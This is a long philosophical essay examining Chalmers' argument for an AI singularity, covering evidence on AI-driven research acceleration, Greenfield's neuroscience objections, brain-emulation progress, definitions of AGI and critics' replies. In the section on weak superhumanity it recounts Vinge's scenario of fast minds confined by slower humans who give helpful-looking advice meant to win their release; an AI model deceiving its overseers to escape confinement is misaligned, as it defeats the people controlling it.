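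They also list possible obstacles. Good ideas may run out, or some tasks may resist automation. Training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Computing power may be the most important constraint. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, which would ease the problem, but nobody knows how far this works.

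Both papers say the threshold has not been reached but is getting closer. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so the two papers don't support it independently. Cunningham works at METR, so much of the public evidence comes from one small group. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish better data, while Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare now.

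### What Chalmers' premises need

Chalmers' argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion in this sense, because "soon after" meant decades in his premises. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples in the first year, with researchers and computing power fixed. If it keeps tripling every year, it grows a hundredfold in about 4 years. If the growth rate is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the efficiency already reached, the same gain takes about 12 years. Cunningham and colleagues would describe the slower case as "fizzling out", although progress never stops. On their figures, a hundredfold gain corresponds to about 30 points, nearly twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how many points separate today's systems from AI++, but weak feedback doesn't refute the amplification premise unless the gains shrink towards a ceiling.

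Such a ceiling might exist. Suppose that building a model requires two kinds of computation, which each make up half the total, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that half entirely, efficiency would only double. Or AI might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, but improve much more slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Chalmers allowed for it in 2010, when he warned that a capacity might keep improving itself while improving few other abilities.

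The equivalence premise has gained the most empirical support. In 2012 Chalmers relied mainly on arguments that human-level AI must be possible, but researchers can now measure machines' progress towards it. They still have to extrapolate from well-defined tasks to the messier range of things an average person does.

The evidence partly supports the extension premise. This progress came from machine learning, which engineers keep improving, rather than from brain emulation, which is harder to extend. This avoids one weakness in Chalmers' case. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models outperform experts who have 8 to 40 hours to work on some optimisation problems. But the same models often fail at complex debugging, and no system exceeds the most intelligent human in all domains.

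The amplification premise still rests on extrapolation. It concerns systems more intelligent than any human that build better successors, generation after generation. So far, the evidence comes from people at one company using AI as an assistant to build better systems over about a year. It shows that better tools can speed up the development of even better ones, as we would expect from Chalmers' proportionality thesis, but a few generations of progress can't show whether the gains would continue to AI++.

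## Does neuroscience give a reason to reject the argument?

In 2012, Chalmers' leading argument that human-level AI is possible was that a brain could be copied, though none of the companies that measure their models' progress built those models that way. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought he had misjudged what copying a brain would involve. In *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012), she offered "some reality checks", organised around the three questions that end his article.

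Chalmers concluded that a singularity is "certainly not out of the question". He argued that people should approach one very carefully, giving machines suitable values and confining the first ones to virtual worlds. Afterwards, people could fit into the new world by uploading themselves gradually and then enhancing their minds. Neuroscience is directly relevant to this last proposal, because uploading means copying a particular person's brain. It is relevant to whether there will be a singularity mainly through the argument from brain emulation.

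According to Awret, Greenfield rejects the argument's claims that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. She considers the brain non-computational. But a non-computational brain could still be a machine in Chalmers' sense, a system of law-governed parts, so her objection to the first claim may only be to the word "machine". She grants that replacing neurons one by one is logically possible, but calls the idea "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality.

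Chalmers replies to three of Greenfield's points: that intelligence requires understanding as well as information processing, that neurons adapt too much for uploading to be easy, and that he never defines "singularity". She is wrong about the last point, since he defines the term in his first paragraph (not in his first sentence, as his reply says) and explains two pages later which of several senses he will use. His only change to the definition in 2012 was to replace "machines" with "systems", so that it would also cover humans who enhance their own intelligence.

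### Dopamine in silicon

Greenfield had explained her doubts about artificial brains fifteen years earlier, in a lecture at Gresham College in London. A neuron signals the next cell by releasing a chemical, called a transmitter, across a narrow gap. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists emphasized that some transmitters excite the next cell and others inhibit it, which made the brain look like a computer full of on-off switches. In *The Brain as a Computer*, Greenfield (1997) argued that this picture leaves out most of the chemistry.

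Greenfield's main example is dopamine. A shortage of it in one group of neurons is the main cause of Parkinson's disease, in which patients want to move but can't. Researchers link an excess of it elsewhere in the brain to schizophrenia. Drugs act on both places at once, so L-DOPA, which boosts dopamine in Parkinson's patients, can make them hallucinate, and chlorpromazine, which blocks it in people with schizophrenia, can disturb their movements. Even when dopamine has no effect of its own, it can change how a neuron responds to other signals for seconds, minutes or perhaps hours.

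Greenfield asks how anyone could reproduce the brain's chemistry in silicon. A modeller could give dopamine a "ten-times enhancing action", but dopamine does many things at once, and other transmitters that share some of its effects play no part in the two diseases she discusses.

This is a difficulty for someone building a chip to work among living neurons, because the chip would have to respond to the right molecules and keep changing along with the neurons around it. It is less of a difficulty for a simulation, because a program can store a separate value for each transmitter, each kind of receptor and each region of the brain, with rules for how they interact. The program doesn't need any dopamine to do this, just as a weather model doesn't need water to distinguish rain from hail.

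Simulating plasticity, the way neurons and their connections change with experience, requires more rules of the same sort. Chalmers says that a simulation can include this adaptation, and that the extra detail is "a difference in degree rather than a difference in kind". He points out that Greenfield herself says this would require simulating all the chemical machinery that makes neurons adaptable.

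But a difference in degree can be enormous. Suppose affordable computing power doubles every two years. If the chemistry makes a simulation a thousand times more demanding, it delays the simulation by ten doublings, or about 20 years. If it makes the simulation a million times more demanding, the delay is about 40 years. Neither delay matters much to an argument that allows centuries. If computing power doubles only every ten years, the delays are about 100 and 200 years, which do matter.

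Chalmers' timetable leaves little room for delay. He expected people to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings, which takes him to about 2300. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" but considers them conservative.

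Chalmers can save some time by asking for less accuracy from the copy. Brain activity normally fluctuates, so the copy needs only to stay roughly within the range of those fluctuations and behave in ways the original person might have behaved. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact copy. But Greenfield's examples suggest that there is little room for error with some chemicals, since too little dopamine in certain parts of the brain can stop a person from moving.

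Chalmers discusses plasticity only as an objection to uploading, and lists Greenfield among the sceptics who don't really engage with his arguments for a singularity. That seems harsh, because her point about plasticity also bears on the equivalence premise, even if it doesn't refute it. An emulation whose neurons never changed couldn't learn anything new, so it would hardly match an average human.

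### Hard, impossible or unnecessary

An objection to emulation may support the claim that emulation is hard, that it is impossible, or that AI requires it. How much it weakens the equivalence premise depends on which claim it supports.

| Claim | Does it defeat the emulation argument? | Does it defeat the equivalence premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation is hard | Only if it would take longer than centuries | Not by itself |
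| Emulation is impossible | Yes | Only if nothing else can produce AI |
| AI requires emulation | No | No |
| AI requires emulation, and emulation is impossible | Yes | Yes |

The brain chemistry Greenfield describes is good evidence that emulation is hard. To show that it is impossible, she would need to identify something in the brain that no simulation could reproduce. In the lecture, she comes closest when she suggests that brain tissue "might well" have properties that no other material can realistically have. The property she means is consciousness, which isn't part of Chalmers' premise.

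Even a proof that brain emulation is impossible would leave other routes to AI open. In 2010 Chalmers named direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, though he doubted that direct programming would succeed. Suppose someone gives emulation a 70% chance of producing AI within centuries, and the other methods a 60% chance if emulation fails. The equivalence premise then has a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88. If Greenfield persuades this person to cut the chance of emulation to 10%, the probability falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.64, a substantial drop that still leaves the premise more likely true than not. Without the other methods, it would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.1.

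A critic therefore needs to show that AI requires emulation, which recent history makes harder to believe. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI borrow the idea of simple units whose connections change with training, but they have no dopamine. They haven't reached human level in everything, so some abilities may still require a closer copy of the brain, but this becomes less likely with each ability that machines acquire without one.

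If AI did require emulation, the extension premise would also be weaker, since emulation isn't clearly extendible. Engineers have no brain more intelligent than a human's to copy, so they would have to modify the copies, which requires knowing what to change.

### From worm to fly

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) requires an emulation to match a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, not only its behaviour. To build one, researchers must record the brain's activity, map its structure, and run the resulting model, preferably with a body. They have made substantial progress on all three since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the field.

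As of October 2025, no method could record every electrical pulse from individual neurons across a whole brain in any animal, even if "whole" means just over 90% of the neurons. For the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, that would mean recording 272 of them at once.

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models that combine the worm's wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the fly's whole brain reproduce the known dynamics of some of its circuits. But reproducing some of what an animal does is much easier than reproducing everything it can do and learn.

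The fly's wiring diagram has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's and was finished 38 years later, a rate of one doubling every 4.3 years. A human has about 86 billion neurons, which is about 19 more doublings. At the same pace, researchers would finish a human wiring diagram in about 83 years, early in the next century. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, and progress could easily speed up or stall. It falls well within Chalmers' time limit but fits poorly with any forecast of human emulation in the next decade or two.

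The worm also shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough. Researchers have had one for about forty years, but they still can't reproduce everything the animal does, even though its nervous system is one of the simplest known. Part of the reason is the chemistry Greenfield points to. A map of which neurons connect doesn't show how strongly each one affects the next, which chemicals alter the effect, or how experience will change it. Given this difficulty with 302 neurons, Chalmers' hope of simulating human cells and their plasticity "very well" by 2100 looks optimistic.

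Chalmers might reply that nobody has spent nearly as much on emulating the worm as companies now spend on AI. He also argued, in reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, that brute-force emulation needs little theory, because people could copy a brain first and learn how it works by experimenting on the copy. Neuroscientists did lack a theory. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* described their findings as sprawling and disjointed, with no overarching account to explain them, and quoted the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel as saying that the best anyone could get was "informed, intelligent opinions".

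Without a theory, however, researchers may have to copy far more than necessary, because they don't know which details they can ignore. Newer software partly gets around this by automatically adjusting a model's unknown values until the model fits the data. For a whole brain, the most useful data would be the recordings that nobody can yet make.

### Can engineers build understanding?

Greenfield's point about understanding would apply to machine learning as well as to emulation. Chalmers answers that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing, and that readers can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout if they prefer. Emulation and evolution then give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, and extendible methods would increase that understanding. Machines that understand more could create successors that understand more still.

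This works if understanding is an ability. A child who understands long division can do unfamiliar sums, find mistakes in other people's work and explain why the method works. A machine that does all this as well as the child has the same ability, so the new argument hardly differs from the old one.

But according to Awret, Greenfield feels that consciousness is crucial for understanding, as well as for values and "wisdom". If understanding has to be conscious, two steps become harder to defend. The first is the last step of the emulation argument, that an emulated brain would be AI. This is true almost by definition if we judge by behaviour, but we need a further argument to show that the emulated brain would be conscious. Chalmers' argument for that is the thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips, which Greenfield dismisses. The second is the amplification premise. We can see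 why a better engineer would build better machines, but not why a more richly conscious engineer would build more richly conscious ones.

So the reply partly assumes what Greenfield denies. Chalmers would have done better to repeat that he measures intelligence by behaviour and to accept her use of the word "understanding". In her lecture, Greenfield borrows the psychologist Donald MacKay's example of an actor who speaks Hamlet's lines without having Hamlet's consciousness. She is right, but a machine that imitates an engineer well enough can design a working chip without having an engineer's consciousness.

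Greenfield's objection threatens the argument only if some task that matters for designing AI is impossible for a machine without consciousness. A possible lead in the lecture is that computer models had worked best for automatic skills, such as braking at a red light, which she contrasts with movements that start from a person's own thoughts. This pattern was reasonable to notice in 1997, but machines have since learned to write programs and hold conversations, which people do consciously, so it no longer favours her.

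Other neuroscientists treat intelligence and consciousness as separate subjects. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asks whether AI could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Someone could accept this and still expect AI++.

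Greenfield also complained in 1997 that people were accepting artificial minds "merely as an article of faith". Bringsjord and his co-authors later made a similar complaint about the singularity. Greenfield wanted believers to outline, at least in theory, how a machine would become conscious. That is a fair demand of someone who predicts conscious machines, but in this argument Chalmers predicts only that machines will be capable.

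### Nunn and the missing culture

In a commentary titled "More Splodge Than Singularity?", the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought that AI would lack something else, which Chalmers takes to be culture. For Francis Heylighen, the missing ingredient is a body. Chalmers replies that if either is crucial, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain along with its physical and cultural surroundings. He admits that this may take more computing power.

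The word "simply" is a little too strong, because culture may affect how intelligence grows as well as what it needs to get started. The philosopher Neil Levy develops this idea in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, where he argues that humans owe much of their success to cumulative culture, in which people build on what earlier generations learned. He concludes that, depending on how "singularity" is defined, one is either less likely than many researchers think or likely to take a form that doesn't threaten us.

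Even a gifted mathematician would probably not invent calculus if raised alone on an island. If designing AI is similar, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker might not design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, because much of the design would depend on knowledge that no single mind could work out. This would be a better objection to the amplification premise than the claim that machines can't have a culture at all.

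Language models have made that claim hard to defend. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they start with much of what earlier generations wrote down. They can also share new results with one another faster than people can. To go far beyond human culture, though, they would have to discover things nobody yet knows, and some of those discoveries would require experiments that take months no matter how many machines there are.

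## Is "more intelligent than humans" clear enough to argue about?

Chalmers defines "singularity", despite Greenfield's complaint, but his definition depends on ranking minds by intelligence, from the average human up to AI++. If nobody can rank minds this way, the argument fails before we even consider its first premise. Several critics who said little else about the premises raised some form of this objection.

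### The measure Chalmers assumes

Chalmers accepts that his argument works only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, since otherwise AI+ and AI++ would make no sense. He begins by assuming a measure of intelligence that gives every system a number. He also stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster.

Even if every system can be given an intelligence score, the choice of scale matters. Suppose four successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each ten times the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ratio between neighbours shrinks from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33. The order stays the same, but the proportional gains now diminish instead of staying constant.

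Chalmers noticed this problem. He says that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails, so he allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That rules out the more blatant rescalings. But the proportionality thesis depends on differences such as whether one superhuman machine is 5% or 10% more intelligent than another, and we can hardly judge those with intuitions that come from dealing with people and animals.

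### An explosion without intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence. Chalmers mentions *g* but grants that it may be a poor guide to machines, whose abilities might not be correlated as ours are. He therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence".

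This version uses two abilities. *G* is an ability that builds on itself, such as programming, and *H* is an ability we care about, such as some kind of reasoning. Write *G*′(*x*) for the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* can create. The argument then runs:

1. Self-amplification: people can create a system with more *G* than they have. From there on, if system *a* has more *G* than system *b*, then *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).
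2. Correlation: among these systems, a high enough level of *G* always brings any given level of *H*.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, both *G* and *H* will rise far beyond human levels.

With gains of 10% a generation, *G* grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, just as intelligence did in the original version. Chalmers allows that *H* may need more growth in *G* than this. If *H* reaches the desired level only when *G* has grown a thousandfold, the process takes 73 generations.

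A weakness of the correlation premise is that it sets no limit on how much *G* is needed to raise *H*. Suppose people have 1 point of *H*, a vastly superhuman system needs 100, and each extra point requires ten times as much *G*. The premise is satisfied, but *H* takes 2,392 generations to reach 100. At one generation a month, *G* would grow a hundredfold in about four years, while *H* would need about two centuries. Chalmers wanted the step from AI+ to AI++ to take decades at most, so he needs a tighter link between *G* and *H* than he states.

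### What the critics found missing

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009, before the paper appeared. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. When audience members asked how anyone could measure intelligence, Chalmers answered that he needed only *G*. Pigliucci wondered what the "I" in "AI" stood for, if not intelligence. He also objected that *G* was unspecified, as were the abilities it was supposed to bring and the mathematical function connecting them.

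The published paper answers part of this. It defines the three labels and says how *G* and *H* must be connected. It doesn't specify which ability *G* is, because the argument is meant to work for any ability that meets the conditions. But anyone who wants to apply the argument has to identify such an ability. Chalmers suggests programming, and says only that it is "not unreasonable" to think it qualifies. Pigliucci can therefore still ask for evidence that some real ability meets both conditions.

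Dennett instead worried, as Chalmers reports it, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replies that such a measure would still capture something we care about, so his conclusion would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure. The first reply is better. Curing diseases and winning wars are human-centred tests, but a machine that far surpassed us at both would change our lives.

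Dennett's worry is more troubling if it concerns what a test leaves out. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember a conversation from that morning, so the examiners don't check. A machine might pass the same exam but remember nothing from that morning. Its score would accurately measure its legal knowledge but would be misleading as a sign of the other abilities that people with that knowledge usually have.

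In their chapter on fideism, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello ask how superhuman machine intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They say they searched the writings of believers in the Singularity for "even an atom of an account" and found nothing. Chalmers' comparison with mice doesn't help them much, since it conveys the size of the gap but not what superhuman intelligence would be like.

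It is less clear that Chalmers needs to give them such an account. We can tell that one chess player is far stronger than another by counting wins, even if nobody can explain how the stronger player thinks. A machine that kept solving problems that the best human teams had failed to solve would be superhuman in the same sense. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, he needs only such results, provided they cover enough kinds of problem.

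### A year of thought in nine hours

Vinge gave a more specific answer in his short reply to the fideism chapter, recalling an idea he had published almost twenty years earlier. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. The test is easy to state: build a machine that passes for human in conversation, then speed it up.

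At 1,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes 8.76 hours, and a forty-year career takes about two weeks. Vinge's example used a speed-up of a million, at which a year takes about 32 seconds. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful-looking advice that would also set them free.

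This idea is clearly meaningful, but it wouldn't satisfy Bringsjord and his co-authors, who had considered speed and dismissed it. They accepted that fast machines with access to all the world's data might do unprecedented things, such as preventing crimes by reading everyone's email, but they saw no "fundamentally new functionality" in that. Vinge partly agreed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He believed that "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed but found it hard to say what it would be like, so he had no account of the difference in kind that Bringsjord and his co-authors were asking for.

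Weak superhumanity doesn't fit Chalmers' definitions either. An average person's mind running 1,000 times faster would count as AI but not as AI+, because he stipulated that speed alone adds no intelligence. By 2012 he was less strict. He thought a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He also conceded that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and that we may simply have to decide which improvements count as intelligence.

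Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so his example needs far more than a thousandfold speed-up. It also assumes that the project was all thinking, when much of it was building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED essay, Kelly (2017) calls this mistake "thinkism". He points out that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Suppose a ten-year research programme consists of nine years of thought and one year of waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thought 1,000 times faster than humans would still need just over a year, so it would finish the programme only about ten times faster.

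An ordinary mind sped up is therefore a clear example of a superhuman mind for the critics to consider, though it is less powerful than AI++. The size of the gap depends on how many hard problems an ordinary mind could solve with far more time. Nobody knows how many, because no ordinary person has had a thousand years to work on one.

### The squirrel's advantage

Kelly takes the objection further than the other critics and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects machines to surpass us in many respects, but he doesn't think any one machine will do everything better than we do. He notes that after two hundred years of industry, no single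 machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

One kind of mind can gain enormous power over another without being better at every task, as long as it is better at the tasks that bring power. People don't surpass squirrels at everything, for example, but they still decide whether a squirrel's wood becomes a car park. Kelly may well be right that intelligence has no single scale, so we should be careful with the word "smarter". But that gives us little reason to think that machines with very different minds would matter less.

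### Restating the premises for AI design

If there is no general scale of intelligence, the argument could instead be about a single ability. AI design is the natural choice, since Good's reasoning depends on it.

| Original premise | Restated for AI design | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Machines will match the people who design AI | The average human is no longer a useful standard, because most people can't design AI |
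| Extension | Machines will soon design AI better than anyone | The step is smaller, because it starts from expert level |
| Amplification | Better designers will soon lead to designers far beyond any human | The comparison with mice fails, because mice design nothing |
| None | Enough skill at designing AI will bring the other abilities we care about | This is an extra premise |

Most of the original support carries over. For example, an emulation of an AI researcher's brain could design AI. The problem of scale also becomes less serious, because we can compare designers by how much computing power their systems need to reach a given result. If one system needs half as much as another, that factor of two isn't arbitrary, though people still have to choose which result to compare them on.

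The argument then needs an extra premise, that machines which get better at designing machines will also get better at other things. Without it, the conclusion is only that machines will become extraordinarily good at designing machines that design machines, which would interest few people outside the field. Chalmers calls the possible failure of this premise a "correlation obstacle" and considers it an open question how closely abilities go together.

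He has a good reply. A brilliant designer could build a machine that is good at medicine without being good at medicine itself. His own example is that better designers, though not expected to be happier themselves, may be better at creating happy systems if they choose to. The reply suits AI design especially well because designing AI, unlike playing chess, produces other abilities. It works best where the designer can test the product, as a machine could by simulating a thousand chip layouts overnight. It works less well for peace treaties, because a machine couldn't try out a thousand of them.

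### Ten scores out of ten

Researchers have since tried to define human-level AI precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches the breadth and strength of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 each, including reasoning, vision and working memory, all taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57.

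Both models are now old, so their total scores matter less than the pattern. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but no points for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would need neurological care, yet a law exam would miss this kind of gap. Hendrycks and colleagues found it with a measure based entirely on human psychology, which suggests that a broad enough human-centred test can limit the distortion Dennett feared.

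The definition largely answers Pigliucci's question about what "AI" means, although a well-educated adult is a higher standard than Chalmers' average human. It doesn't help define AI+ or AI++, because the scale stops at 100. A machine that just matched a well-educated adult in every ability would get the same score as one that far surpassed every human who has ever lived. Speed is one of the ten abilities and is worth 10 points. GPT-5 already had 3 of them, so running it a thousand times faster could add at most 7.

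The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area, so a severe weakness in one area counts heavily. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 5.7 out of 10. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for drawing on a century of test construction and naming its human standard precisely, but finds it ambiguous about whether a machine that performs only when prompted should count. Chalmers can leave that question open, because a machine that designs successors only on request still has the capacity to design them. Its lack of initiative would at most be a motivational defeater.

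The extra premise depends largely on whether machines' abilities rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a common factor in the test scores of AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Among 19 models that had all taken the same five tests, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. The figure fell to 77% once he removed the trend over time, because part of it came from newer models being better at everything.

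The common factor may also be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to build models specialised for reasoning. Programming, Chalmers' example of *G*, had almost no correlation with one difficult test of general knowledge. Krakauer treats his results as provisional, and the 64% comes from only four models.

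Even a very strong correlation would be weak evidence for the extra premise, because companies train their models in all these skills at once, and the scores could rise together for that reason alone. A better experiment would train a model further in AI design only, then check whether it had also become better at chemistry or could build another model that was. Either improvement would help Chalmers.

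## Which premises did the critics deny, and did they need to?

Chalmers numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the singularity would have to say which one was wrong. Two years later, he judged that three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, had engaged his arguments in detail. The other four, Aleksander, Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn, had expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". The three mild sceptics, Dennett, Hanson and Prinz, had engaged them "at least a little".

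Chalmers was judging his own critics, and his argument looks stronger if most of them missed it. But he gave reasons for his verdicts, and readers can compare those verdicts with the account by Awret, the guest editor, who sorted most of the symposium papers by the part of the argument they concern. Awret isn't fully independent, because he and Chalmers planned the symposium together. Awret's account also leaves out Bringsjord, who joined later.

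### Ten replies compared

The table combines Chalmers' and Awret's accounts of the symposium papers and adds the chapter on fideism. It omits Hanson, who, according to Awret, agrees with all three premises.

| Critic | Premise or step challenged | Reason given | Kind of reply | Engaged, in Chalmers' view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | None | Human measures of intelligence are too human-centred; the internet is a nearer danger | Rejects the topic | A little |
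| Greenfield | Equivalence | Neurons adapt too much to copy easily; intelligence requires understanding | Attacks the support | Not really |
| Nunn | Equivalence | Human intelligence depends on culture | Attacks the support | Not really |
| Heylighen | Equivalence and amplification | Intelligence needs a body and surroundings; a lack of values would slow any explosion | Attacks the support | Not really |
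| Aleksander | Equivalence and amplification | AI is far from human level; designing a superior mind takes complete self-knowledge | Denies a premise, at least for the foreseeable future | Not really |
| McDermott | Extension and amplification | Every method of improvement has limits | Attacks the support; also rejects the topic | In detail |
| Plotnitsky | Equivalence | The brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce in time | Attacks the support | In detail |
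| Prinz | Mainly the "absent defeaters" clause | Something will probably destroy humanity first | Expects a defeater | A little |
| Bringsjord, "Logically Brittle" | At least one of the three | Ordinary computers can't create a more powerful class of machine | Denies a premise | In detail |
| Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello | Mainly equivalence | Nobody has good enough grounds for it | Attacks the support | Not judged |

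All four critics who supposedly failed to engage with Chalmers' argument disputed something it depends on. Aleksander is the clearest case. He held that people can't design a system more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. According to Awret, he also argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. This is an objection to the proportionality thesis, which the amplification premise rests on. Chalmers says he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on this thesis, but if Awret's account is right, Aleksander at least raised the main problem with it.

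Chalmers has a good answer to the point about self-knowledge. Machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours, so nobody has to understand the human mind first. Engineers have since trained models that write long programs, and they did it without a complete theory of the mind. His answer doesn't address the point about diminishing returns.

The verdicts also look uneven. Chalmers credits Dennett with engaging a little for one remark about measuring intelligence, even though he says it gives no reason to deny any premise. He gives Aleksander no credit, although Aleksander offered two reasons. Perhaps by "engaging" Chalmers means discussing his own reasons for the premises, as McDermott and Plotnitsky did. On that reading his verdicts are more accurate but less damaging, because a critic can refute a premise without discussing the case for it.

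McDermott did discuss Chalmers' reasons, with mixed success. He called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a gain of at least δ, a fixed positive amount, in every generation. This answers the mathematical objection, but a sceptic should question the stipulation itself. McDermott did so, arguing that no method of building AI is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods, which he calls "hill-leaping". Improving one method step by step can lead to a dead end, like climbing to the top of the nearest hill, but a good enough designer could jump to the side of a higher one.

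Awret reports a broader objection from McDermott, who doubted that programming or artificial evolution would be extendible and thought hardware progress depends on breakthroughs nobody can predict. If Awret is right, part of McDermott's criticism concerns the extension premise, where Chalmers does rely on extendible methods. That criticism does limited harm to the premise, since Chalmers says McDermott allows that there could be AI+.

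### Bringsjord's argument from computability

In "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle", Selmer Bringsjord did what Chalmers had asked and argued that a premise must be false. He ranks systems by what they can compute. Every ordinary computer is a Turing-level system, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Turing showed that no such system can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops.

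A super-Turing system could answer some questions that no program can. *Supermachines and Superminds* gives the example of an accelerating Turing machine, which is logically possible, though nobody knows how to build one. Suppose its first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so it could find out whether any given program ever stops by running it for two seconds.

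Chalmers finds two arguments in Bringsjord's paper:

- The creation argument: AI starts at the Turing level, and Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, so AI will never lead to AI++.
- The human-advantage argument: people are super-Turing, but AI can only be Turing-level, so AI will never reach human level.

The mathematics behind the creation argument is sound. No ordinary program can determine whether any given program stops. An ordinary program therefore can't write another program that does so, because running the two in sequence would itself be an ordinary program for the task.

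Chalmers replies that one system can be far more intelligent than another without belonging to a higher computational class. If people are Turing-level, then so are mice and apes, yet a mouse and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of the class. A program that plays chess badly and one that beats every grandmaster are both Turing-level. Chalmers' reply is decisive because the creation argument works only if AI++ has to be super-Turing, and nothing in his definition requires that.

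He also questions whether Turing-level machines are unable to create super-Turing ones. The theorem covers a machine that uses only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, a machine with an ordinary program might find them and assemble them into a device. Similarly, a program that follows fixed rules can't generate truly random numbers, but a robot running one could build a detector and read them off a radioactive source. If nature contains no super-Turing processes, then presumably people are Turing-level too, and the comparison between mice and Einstein applies, so the creation argument fails in that case as well.

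As for the human-advantage argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think people are super-Turing. Bringsjord doesn't argue for that claim in this paper, though elsewhere he has appealed to Gödel's theorem. The theorem implies that any consistent program for proving truths of arithmetic will miss some of them. Supposedly a person can see that a missed statement is true, and so can't be running that program. A common answer is that the person can see this only if they know the program is consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a program as complicated as a human mind.

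*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "no", makes the more general point that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thinking isn't computable. It adds that no such argument has won general acceptance, whereas Turing's result on the halting problem has. This doesn't show that people are Turing-level, but Bringsjord is the one who needs a proof, since he claims that AI can never match us.

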